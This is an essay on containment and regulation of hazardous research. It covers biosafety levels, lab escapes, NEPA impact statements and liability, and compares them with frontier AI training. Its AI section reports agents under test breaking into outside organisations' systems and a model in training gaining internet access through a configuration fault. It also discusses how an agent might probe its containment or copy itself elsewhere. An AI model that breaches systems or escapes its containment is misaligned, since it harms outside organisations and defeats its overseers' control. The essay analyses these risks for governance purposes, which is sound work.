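Compulsory reports inform regulators after an accident, while laboratory safety rules are meant to keep germs inside the building even when somebody makes a mistake. Biologists have worked under such rules for half a century, and in 2026 AI developers found that they needed something similar.

### Four levels of containment

Laboratories that handle germs commonly work at one of four biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

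| Level | Typical organism | Barriers it adds | Procedures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | A sink, and benches that are easy to clean | Hand-washing, no eating, no sucking liquid into a tube by mouth |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Cabinets that draw air away from the worker, for jobs that might splash or make a mist | Training for the particular germ, limited access |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, the SARS virus | Two sets of doors, and air that flows only inwards | All open work with the germ in cabinets, medical checks on staff |
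| 4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, filters on outgoing air, treatment of all waste | A change of clothes on the way in and a shower on the way out |

The inward airflow comes from fans that keep the pressure inside the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so if a door seal fails, air leaks in rather than out. But some of the most useful precautions, such as not sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, are very cheap. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study of 50 typhoid infections in laboratories. The cause was known in 23 of them, and 16 of those came from mouth pipetting.

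Biosafety deals with accidents, while biosecurity deals with theft and deliberate misuse. Air filters and double doors do not stop an employee with a key from stealing a pathogen. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, although a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The two aims can conflict, because a sign on the door that names the pathogen warns cleaners of the danger but also shows a thief where to find it.

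### Rules that follow the money

Scientists met at Asilomar in 1975, after their moratorium on certain DNA experiments, and agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated risk. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023), their recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the American guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and, for riskier experiments, also required weakened organisms. This second safeguard is biological containment in the narrow sense, and it still works after an organism escapes the laboratory. One approved strain of *E. coli*, for example, needed a nutrient that the human gut does not supply, so it would probably have died inside anyone who swallowed it.

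Asilomar left biological warfare off its agenda, as Sundaram notes, and the 1976 guidelines were also about accidents. Later laws addressed security. In 1996, after a man in Ohio had obtained plague bacteria by mail order, Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, it required laboratories that merely possess such pathogens to register, and their staff to pass background checks.

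American laboratories now work under a mixture of these measures.

| Measure | Legal force | Who can fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on engineered DNA, since 1976 | Condition of funding | Institutions with no NIH money for such work |
| Federal biosafety manual, which defines the four levels, since 1984 | Guidance, unless a funder or regulator adopts it | Anyone who is not bound to follow it |
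| Select-agent law, since 1996 and 2002 | Binding, with inspections | Laboratories whose germs are not on the list |
| Gain-of-function policy, 2026 | Condition of funding | Privately funded laboratories |

A private company that takes no federal money and works with an unlisted germ can therefore avoid all four, although general workplace safety law still applies. Relying on a list is a particular weakness when the technology is new. Althouse (2017), in *Workshop Summary for Maintaining Innovation and Security in Biotechnology*, calls a list-based approach "problematic at best" now that scientists can in principle engineer new pathogens from scratch. The same summary describes the spread of community laboratories, where amateurs and underemployed biologists run projects on as little as $1,000. Most of those projects are harmless, but a regulator that works through research grants will not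 find out about the harmful ones.

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory that no federal inspector had been looking for. It held about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

Canada does this better. Since 2015, it has required a licence for most work with human pathogens, regardless of who funds the work. No treaty imposes a similar requirement worldwide. Baum and Wilson point out that the Convention on Biological Diversity directs countries to manage the risks of modified organisms but does not require secure laboratories or safety training.

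### Birmingham, Beijing, Atlanta and Lanzhou

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and in September she became the last person known to have died of the disease. Official investigators thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court later acquitted the university, and nobody has established the route for certain. It is much clearer that oversight failed, because government advisers had inspected the laboratory twice and both times recommended that the work continue, even though its facilities fell well short of the required standard.

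The virus that causes SARS escaped from three laboratories in Asia between August 2003 and April 2004, just after the world had stopped the original epidemic. A student in Singapore caught it from a contaminated sample of a different virus. In Taiwan, a scientist at a maximum-containment military laboratory caught it while cleaning up a spill. In Beijing, researchers fell ill after a procedure for killing the virus apparently failed. Blacksell and colleagues count one case in Singapore, one in Taiwan and 11 in Beijing, where 747 people were exposed, and they attribute all three escapes to procedural errors. People with SARS are most infectious when they are plainly ill, which helped health officials find their contacts in time. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear would have been much harder to stop.

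In June 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta had sent live anthrax to laboratories with weaker protection. This happened because staff wrongly believed a chemical treatment had killed the bacteria, not because the building's containment had failed. Dozens of employees may have had contact with live spores, but none fell ill. The laboratory had no approved written procedure for the work, and it had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough. A year later, an Army laboratory in Utah turned out to have shipped live anthrax after a similar mistake.

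The largest of these accidents happened in the summer of 2019 at an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. The factory used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its exhaust and infected 10,528 people. Brucellosis causes fever and joint pain that can last for years, but it rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak did not keep spreading after the leak stopped. Safety rules written for research can fail to cover factories like this one, which handle far larger quantities of bacteria than any laboratory.

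Blacksell and colleagues found 16 reported escapes between 2000 and 2021. In their table, they attribute ten to procedural errors and one to an engineering failure, the leaky pipe behind Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak, and give no cause for the other five. They also found 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and traced 69.3 percent of the infections to procedural errors.

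"Procedural error" is a very broad category here. It includes inadequate training and the wrong choice of protective equipment, which are failures of management rather than of individual workers. The people who make the mistakes are also not usually beginners. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, and most of those infected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. A mandatory introductory course would probably have done little for them, and having a second person check that the anthrax is dead would do more.

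### Why nobody knows the rate

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of laboratories or, better, the hours people spent working with each germ. There are no worldwide figures for any of these.

Counts of laboratory accidents depend mostly on how the accidents are found and counted. In 2025, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, extended the search to 2024 and found 712 human infections. At the earlier pace, the extra three years or so would have added only about 45 to the original 309, so most of the increase probably comes from finding more reports or counting them differently. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites 11 infections in American reports on select agents over seven years, and 94 in a survey of Belgium over about six. The difference presumably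 reflects coverage rather than greater danger in Belgium, since the survey asked about all germs and the American system covers only the listed ones.

The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the earlier review, probably more because Americans report infections well than because they work unsafely. Almost half of the 309 were cases of a single type of *Salmonella*, including an outbreak of 109 cases among people linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 states. Only three of the 309 involved germs from the most dangerous group, but few people work with those germs, so the low count does not show that a level 4 laboratory is safer per hour of work. One of the three infections killed a Russian researcher, who caught Ebola when she pricked herself with a needle.

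*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that no earlier list of such events is complete, partly because the case studies behind these lists rely on self-reporting. The worst events may be missing or disputed. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 closely matched viruses from around 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer, and by one estimate it killed roughly 700,000 people. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Counting it as an escape would change the average harm per escape by more than all other entries combined.

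### Fifty laboratories over ten years

Suppose that 50 laboratories each have a 0.2 percent chance per year of a serious escape. (Fifty is close to the number of level 4 laboratories in the world. The 0.2 percent is invented.) If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

because ten years of 50 laboratories make 500 laboratory-years. Each laboratory could truthfully describe an escape as very unlikely, with a 98 percent chance of getting through the decade without one.

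Halving the yearly chance to 0.1 percent lowers the total to about 39 percent. Halving the number of laboratories has almost exactly the same effect, and doing both lowers the total to about 22 percent. This is a good argument for Wilson's proposal to cap the number of dangerous laboratories. On these figures, a cap works as well as better equipment and training, though it sounds cruder.

The calculation assumes that all the laboratories are equally dangerous. If instead ten of them have a 0.8 percent chance each and the other 40 have 0.05 percent, the average is still 0.2 percent and the total is still 63 percent. Closing the ten worst would lower the total to 18 percent, but closing the 25 safest would leave it at 58 percent. The benefit of a cap therefore depends on how well the regulator knows which laboratories to close, which it has to learn through Wilson's other proposals, registration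 and inspection.

Escapes are too rare, though, for inspectors to judge laboratories by counting them. In the original example, the chance of a decade without an escape is 37 percent before a reform that halves the rate and 61 percent after it, so such a decade is weak evidence that the reform worked. Inspectors have to look at things that fail more often, such as door seals, airflow alarms and tests of whether a treated sample is dead.

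Smallpox is the nearest thing to a test of capping the number of laboratories that hold a pathogen. Dozens of laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s. Governments then destroyed or transferred their stocks, partly in response to Janet Parker's death, and since 1984 only two laboratories have officially kept it. No known smallpox infection has come from a laboratory since. But in July 2014, workers clearing out a cold store at the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus. The vials had gone unrecorded for decades, despite the cap, because nobody had a complete inventory.

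### AI agents that reached the outside world

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that allegation. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

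These accidents happened during testing, so a permit required only before release would have come too late. OpenAI's own rules had a similar gap. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only in some cases.

OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that it could not rely on isolation alone, and it changed how it trains models. It explained the changes in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises them in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's most advanced models now train without a live internet connection, inside several layers of isolation with restricted permissions. A central "control room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so OpenAI does not depend on each research team to build its own off switch.

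The new barriers did not hold completely. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration fault and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order, and in the Australian case the company noticed nothing for at least a month.

Anthropic described a narrower response in August. It halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

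On 28 September, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) links safety cases to the decision to deploy a system, so OpenAI's proposal moves the requirement much earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since new abilities emerge as models improve.

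It also matters who reads the documents. OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its systems, and one of them, METR, will examine the alignment and monitoring of its largest reinforcement learning run. This is a real improvement on OpenAI assessing itself. However, OpenAI signed agreements with these assessors, whereas a government inspector can enter a laboratory against its wishes and suspend its right to hold pathogens.

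### How far is an AI model like a germ?

In both computing and laboratory work, a routine mistake can defeat an expensive barrier. Someone may misconfigure a computer network or wrongly assume that a chemical treatment has worked. The nuclear industry learned earlier that barriers are not always enough. Althouse reports that reactor designers had considered three physical barriers adequate until it became clear, from 1965 onwards, that containment could not control every accident.

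The example's 0.2 percent risk of escape accounts only for accidents, such as a torn glove. But an AI agent, unlike a virus, can look for weaknesses in its containment. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may try one route after another, and may find within an afternoon the kind of flaw that would go unnoticed for years in a biology laboratory. A model also changes as it trains, and could become more dangerous partway through, as if a pathogen moved up a risk group during an experiment. This is a good reason to review the safety case during a training run as well as at the start.

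Few companies train the most advanced models, so capping the number of developers would achieve little. The risk grows with the number of runs instead. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious escape, 10,000 runs would carry a 63 percent chance of at least one, the same as the 50 laboratories over a decade. A large developer might do that many runs in a week.

AI is easier to contain than a pathogen in some ways. Developers can switch off an agent that still runs on the developer's own computers, which is impossible with an epidemic, but they lose this advantage if the model copies itself elsewhere. The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI company trains a model in order to connect it to the world, whereas a laboratory never intends to release its smallpox. OpenAI's staff already let models use the internet, the company's code and its internal messages before any public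 release. Containment can protect the public during training, but after that the company has to rely on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour.

### The price of stricter rules

Scientists' complaints about the paperwork are sometimes justified. Althouse notes that poorly designed incentives can make a field less safe. A form that a researcher signs every month without reading protects nobody. But the CDC's anthrax accident happened partly because a document was missing. The cost also looks modest compared with the harm from an escape. If inspecting each of the 50 laboratories cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $10 million. Halving the rate of escapes would prevent one every 20 years on average, so the inspections would pay for themselves if a serious escape did more than $200 million of damage. The British foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007, which killed no people, cost around £150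 million, or about $300 million at the time.

False assurance worries me less in a laboratory that fails its inspection than in one that passes.

The Birmingham laboratory passed inspection twice, and the Taiwanese scientist caught SARS in a laboratory with the highest safety rating. Trust in containment can also lead scientists to do more dangerous work. If better containment halves the chance of an escape but leads scientists to study a germ that would do three times the damage, the expected harm rises by half. Unannounced visits and practical tests help because a laboratory can't prepare for them as it would for a review of its documents.

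Stricter rules slow research down. After the 2014 accident, the CDC stopped its high-containment laboratories from sending out biological material, including some for work on diagnosing disease, until it had reviewed their procedures. OpenAI says its new checks delay releases. Capping the number of laboratories has another drawback, since an outbreak may start far from the few that remain. It therefore makes sense to cap work that creates or grows the most dangerous germs, without restricting the hospital laboratories that only identify them.

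The objection that risk will move elsewhere is harder to answer. Suppose a country closes 25 of the 50 laboratories, and five of them reopen abroad under lax rules, with a 1 percent chance of an escape each year. Those five would together be as dangerous as the 25 that closed, so the cap would not have reduced the total risk. Wilson wanted a treaty for this reason, one that set the same rules for private and public laboratories. Without a treaty, a government can at least regulate private work at home, as Canada does, and refuse to fund foreign laboratories that it cannot inspect. AI developers face the same problem, because a company that trains its models offline and stops for 11 days after a fault may fall behind a competitor that does neither.

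## Do impact statements change decisions?

Impact statements are meant to inform the decision about whether to do dangerous work at all, which comes before laboratory rules govern how people do it. The usual model is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970. More than 100 countries now have something similar.

### How the American procedure works

NEPA applies when a federal agency proposes a "major federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Funding or approving somebody else's project can count, so the agency need not do the work itself. It goes through up to four steps:

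1. The agency checks whether the action belongs to a category that it has already judged harmless, such as routine repairs to a building. About 95 percent of reviews end here, according to an estimate that the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014.
2. If the action is not in such a category, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. If this shows no significant effect, the agency says so publicly and goes ahead.
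3. If the effects would be significant, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement. It must cover the expected effects, the harm that nobody could avoid, and the alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published a draft, invited public comments and answered them in the final version.
4. The agency announces its decision and gives its reasons.

Opponents can then sue. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that judges must make sure the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. But judges cannot make the agency choose the safer option. The Supreme Court wrote in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

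In 1997, opponents sued in Hawaii to stop NASA from launching Cassini, a probe that carried plutonium and was due to swing back past the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA projected about 5,000 deaths if the probe burned up in the atmosphere. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that NASA won easily because it had studied the possible accidents. Whether the mission was unreasonably dangerous had no bearing on the case.

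Wilson would require statements on human health and social effects as well as the environment. This would fill a gap in NEPA. After the Three Mile Island accident, neighbours argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health because they feared another accident, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that NEPA did not require regulators to consider the effects of that fear. For a new AI system, a social statement could cover lost jobs or increased surveillance, neither of which has much effect on the physical environment.

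### Bacteria in a potato field

In June 1983, NIH approved a plan by Berkeley scientists to put altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans in northern California to protect the plants from frost. This would have been the first NIH-approved release of engineered organisms outdoors. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, and several others sued, arguing that NIH had not properly assessed the experiment or its own general policy of approving releases.

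NIH had a weak record to defend. It had banned all such releases in 1976, and it warned in its impact statement at the time that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread even after the experiments stopped. In 1978, it gave its director the power to waive the ban but did not write a new statement.

A district court halted the Berkeley experiment and all similar approvals in May 1984. In February 1985, the D.C. Circuit lifted the halt on similar approvals but kept the experiment on hold until NIH completed a proper assessment. The judges found that NIH had given too little attention to the possibility that the bacteria were dangerous, but did not find that they were dangerous.

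The scientists ran the experiment in 1987, and monitoring found no sign of harm. The lawsuit led to a more careful assessment but did not change the eventual decision. It also caused some delay, as did new permit rules and local opposition.

Later suits by the same group had less effect. The Army was renovating a facility in Utah where it might later test genetically altered materials. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), a judge found the Army's short assessment of the renovation inadequate, but held that the future tests were too speculative to assess because the Army had not yet proposed them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, because the Army would already have paid for the building by the time it proposed any tests. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989) reports that another judge excused NIH from updating its 1970s impact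 statement because new developments had not increased the risks beyond those the statement covered.

### Two colliders

Brookhaven National Laboratory planned to start colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and in 1999 they reported that they could firmly exclude it, partly because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

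Outsiders then found mistakes in how physicists had described the risk. Johnson recounts that one of the panel's models showed only that the chance of disaster was at most one in 10,000, which the panel had called a comfortable margin. By comparison, American regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of a single death. The panel lowered its upper bound to one in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable" after Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected.

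A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, wrote that Brookhaven could safely run its collider for 500 million years. But they had calculated only an upper limit on the risk of destroying the planet, which was one in 500 million per year. If the true risk were that high, running the collider for 500 million years would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the planet.

Judge Richard Posner pointed out that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted to use the results. None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, and Francesco Calogero, another critic, thought the risk was tiny.

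Walter Wagner, a former nuclear safety officer, sued in New York and relied entirely on NEPA. The judge did not decide whether Brookhaven had complied, because Wagner had already filed a similar suit in San Francisco.

In 2008, Wagner tried again with Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They asked a court in Hawaii to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?*, they argued that because the United States had contributed some $531 million, it owed the public an impact statement on the chance that the collider would create a black hole that would swallow the world. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, ruling that the US contribution was not a major federal action because it covered less than 10 percent of the cost. The Ninth Circuit later also rejected the case, but on the ground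 that it saw no credible threat of harm.

The campaigners in the bacteria case had several advantages over Wagner. One agency was clearly responsible for the experiment, and people understood how bacteria spread. The campaigners also had to show only that NIH had not assessed the experiment adequately, so a judge could rule for them without taking sides on the science. The collider suits seemed to require a judge to take seriously a danger that nearly all physicists dismissed.

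Even a successful lawsuit against Brookhaven would have produced only an impact statement. Johnson notes that writing a statement can lead an agency to improve its plans, for example by redesigning a building or handling waste differently. But Brookhaven could have removed the risk only by giving up the experiment.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Physicists never published a probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC. However, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such a small number at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability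 is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The number in the safety report is P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The second term of the formula adds the probability that the argument is wrong and disaster follows.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The full probability is then

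0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. With eight billion people at stake, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 8,000.

The paper suggests that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. It cites a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. High stakes alone do not prevent mistakes. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

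Brookhaven's safety case had its own flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had already been running for five years. They corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano objected that one could apply the same one-in-a-thousand doubt to anything. The paper answers that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could end the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. A related worry, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that a frightening enough story could block any project. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this worry irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are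 far from tiny.

The more serious weakness is that, as Ord and colleagues admit, nobody has much idea how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety report doesn't make disaster likely. If the chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example would be only two in a billion. For the LHC, they calculated that if the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster from a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. Their reasoning is good grounds for distrusting the smallest published risks, but it doesn't show how large the true risks are.

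Safety reports can reduce the problem by adding a second argument that does not depend on the first. In the example, if each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, both would be flawed only once in a million cases, and the total would fall to about two in a billion. CERN's 2008 analysis of black holes did something like this. It argued that they would evaporate, and that even if they did not, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

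Wilson uses two probabilities to cast doubt on CERN's assurances. He reports that Toby Ord put the risk from the LHC between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and cites the 2010 journal version of *Probing the Improbable*. The 2008 version gives no such estimate and only illustrates what would make the risk acceptable. The range is probably Ord's personal judgement, since *Reason* printed the same one in a correction after hearing from him. Wilson also credits the astronomer Martin Rees with a figure of one in 50 million. That is the same as the CERN group's upper limit for Brookhaven's collider over ten years, so it may refer to that collider rather than the LHC.

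### Long documents and modest changes

In 2020, the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) reported that a final impact statement averaged about 660 pages. For statements completed between 2010 and 2018, the process took an average of four and a half years. Big projects also wait for money, new designs and other permits, so NEPA does not account for all of that time. CEQ later reported a median of just over two years for 2024.

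Lawsuits are rare overall but common for large projects. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, estimated that opponents sued over about one NEPA decision in 450. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found lawsuits over 28 percent of the large energy and transport projects they examined, all of which had full impact statements. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permits, studied appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, and the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency had published its review, so opponents often delayed a project without changing it.

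Impact statements may do more good before anybody sues. Ruple and Capone (2016) compared oil and gas companies' original proposals in the American West with the plans the government approved, and found that the approved plans would generally do less environmental damage. This suggests that the reviews helped, although companies that expect to bargain may ask for more than they want, and other laws also protected the land. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes, however, that impact assessments have rarely informed advance decisions about risk and have often become largely procedural. Both may be right, because predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than moving a drilling site.

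In May 2025, the Supreme Court made agencies' decisions harder to challenge in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil, and the federal agency in charge had written an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, but all eight justices who took part disagreed. In the main opinion, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. An agency that funds a powerful new biological technique might now argue that other laboratories' uses of it are separate projects.

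In 2023, Congress limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation. The same law exempted projects with minimal federal funding from review. A federal court in Hawaii had given a similar reason for dismissing a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider. A July 2025 law lets developers pay a fee to have a statement completed within a year.

The change that matters most for catastrophic risk is that no government-wide regulation now requires agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes, though they can still do so. The Council on Environmental Quality had required this since 1986, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. In 2025 it withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act and left agencies to write their own procedures. Several have made public comment on draft impact statements optional.

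### Impact assessments for AI

The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from certain organisations that use high-risk AI. They include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe whom it will affect, how it might harm them, how people will supervise it and how someone can complain. They must send the results to a regulator but do not have to wait for approval. The requirement was to begin in August 2026, but the EU delayed it to December 2027 when it postponed its high-risk rules.

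This assessment is useful for a bank that might turn down borrowers unfairly. It does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because the bank knows how it uses the system but not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The model's developer is better able to assess that.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outsiders were involved in the assessment. The law forbids materially false statements about those risks, but nobody has to approve the assessment before the release.

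In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, though not with all of its reasoning. But the model had been on sale since May, so the report could inform only later decisions.

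Reports like this raise Ord's problem, which is that the risk if an argument is flawed can outweigh the risk the argument estimates. Suppose a developer puts the risk from a model at one in 100,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that its argument is unsound and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in 2,000. Readers should therefore spend more time looking for flaws in the argument than checking the final number.

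### Can the developer be its own judge?

A developer knows its product best but also wants to sell it. The Brookhaven panel had a similar conflict of interest, and the mistakes in both collider reports made the experiment sound safer than the calculations showed. Wilson concludes that an independent risk assessment should be compulsory. In the United States, however, the 2023 reforms let a company write the impact statement for its own project under an agency's supervision.

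Independent authors may be hard to find for a new technology, because most of the people who understand it work on it. Ord and colleagues suggest using two teams instead. One would try to assess the risk objectively, the other would argue that the danger was real, and they would criticise each other's work in several rounds. Publishing an assessment also lets outsiders correct it, as Kent did after reading the Brookhaven panel's calculations.

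Impact assessments would do more to change decisions if regulators could use them to refuse a permit and stop a project. An agency that only has to take a hard look can describe a serious danger in detail and then accept it. But a developer has more reason to play down a danger if admitting it could mean losing the permit, so a regulator with the power to refuse needs independent reviewers more than one without it.

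Regulators can also check predictions afterwards, which NEPA does not generally require. Ralf Buckley did this for Australian impact statements in 1991 and found that their testable predictions were 44 percent accurate on average, and only 33 percent accurate where the damage turned out worse than predicted. Regulators cannot check predictions of catastrophe this way, but they can check a developer's predictions of smaller failures. If a developer says that each of 200 safeguards has a 1 percent chance of failing within a year, about two should fail. If that estimate is right and the failures are independent, the chance of eight or more failing is only about 0.1 percent. Eight failures would therefore give the regulator good reason to distrust the developer's estimates of larger disasters too.

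Assessments also need to be checked when the project changes. Brookhaven's panel had assessed a ten-year programme of collisions between gold nuclei. By 2016, the collider was in its second decade, had also used copper and uranium, and could produce many times more collisions than its original design allowed. According to Johnson, nobody had carried out a new safety assessment.

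## Should anyone be liable when no harm has occurred?

A laboratory that ignores its own risk assessment loses nothing unless an accident follows or the law penalizes the neglect. Wilson wanted such a penalty but wrote only a few words about it.

Liability without harm has precedent. In 1993, the English Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its air-conditioning system that can cause Legionnaires' disease. The museum argued that prosecutors had to show that the bacteria had escaped into the air outside. The judges disagreed because the law required the museum not to expose the public to risks, and a possible danger was enough to break that law.

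### Five forms of liability without harm

The phrase can cover five arrangements, which differ in what sets off the payment and who receives it.

| Form | Example | What sets it off | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and orders | A fine for a missing safeguard | Breach of a safety duty | The state |
| Crimes of endangerment | Drunk driving | Conduct that puts people in danger | The state, which can also imprison |
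| Civil claims for risk | The cost of medical checks after exposure to a poison | Exposure to danger | The people exposed |
| Payments before harm | Compulsory insurance, bonds, risk charges | Starting or continuing the activity | An insurer or a public fund |
| Near-miss damages | Large damages after a small AI accident | A small harm that could have been a catastrophe | Mainly the victims of the small harm |

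Wilson meant fines and orders. Near-miss damages are a borderline case because someone must suffer a loss before anyone can sue, but most of the payment is for a disaster that never happened.

Strict liability is easily confused with liability without harm, but it removes only the need to prove fault, and someone must still have been harmed. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability to AI developers. The institute compares their work to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence.

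Breaking a rule is usually not enough to convict someone of endangerment. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, prosecutors must show that a person consciously ignored a substantial risk of death or serious injury to someone else. This is hard to prove against a large company if one engineer knew about the flaw and another approved the release. But the threat of prison can deter managers even when their company has no money left to pay fines.

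English judges can set a penalty for a health and safety offence even when no one was injured. Under the sentencing guideline, they must consider how bad the harm could have been and how likely it was. For a company with annual revenue of at least £50 million, the starting point for the fine is £4 million for the most serious combination of danger and blame.

### Why punish a risk that came to nothing?

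Suppose two laboratories have identical leaky pipes, and both managers know but do nothing. One leak infects a farmer's herd, while the other causes no harm before someone replaces the pipe. Both managers made the same decision, so it seems unfair to punish only the unlucky one.

This argument from luck is persuasive about blame, but it does not by itself show that waiting for harm gives people too little reason to be careful. The law can make up for infrequent penalties by making them larger. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* gives the example of a manufacturer whose defective bolts go unnoticed in four out of five of the accidents they cause. If the manufacturer pays five times the damage in the fifth case, its total payments match the total damage.

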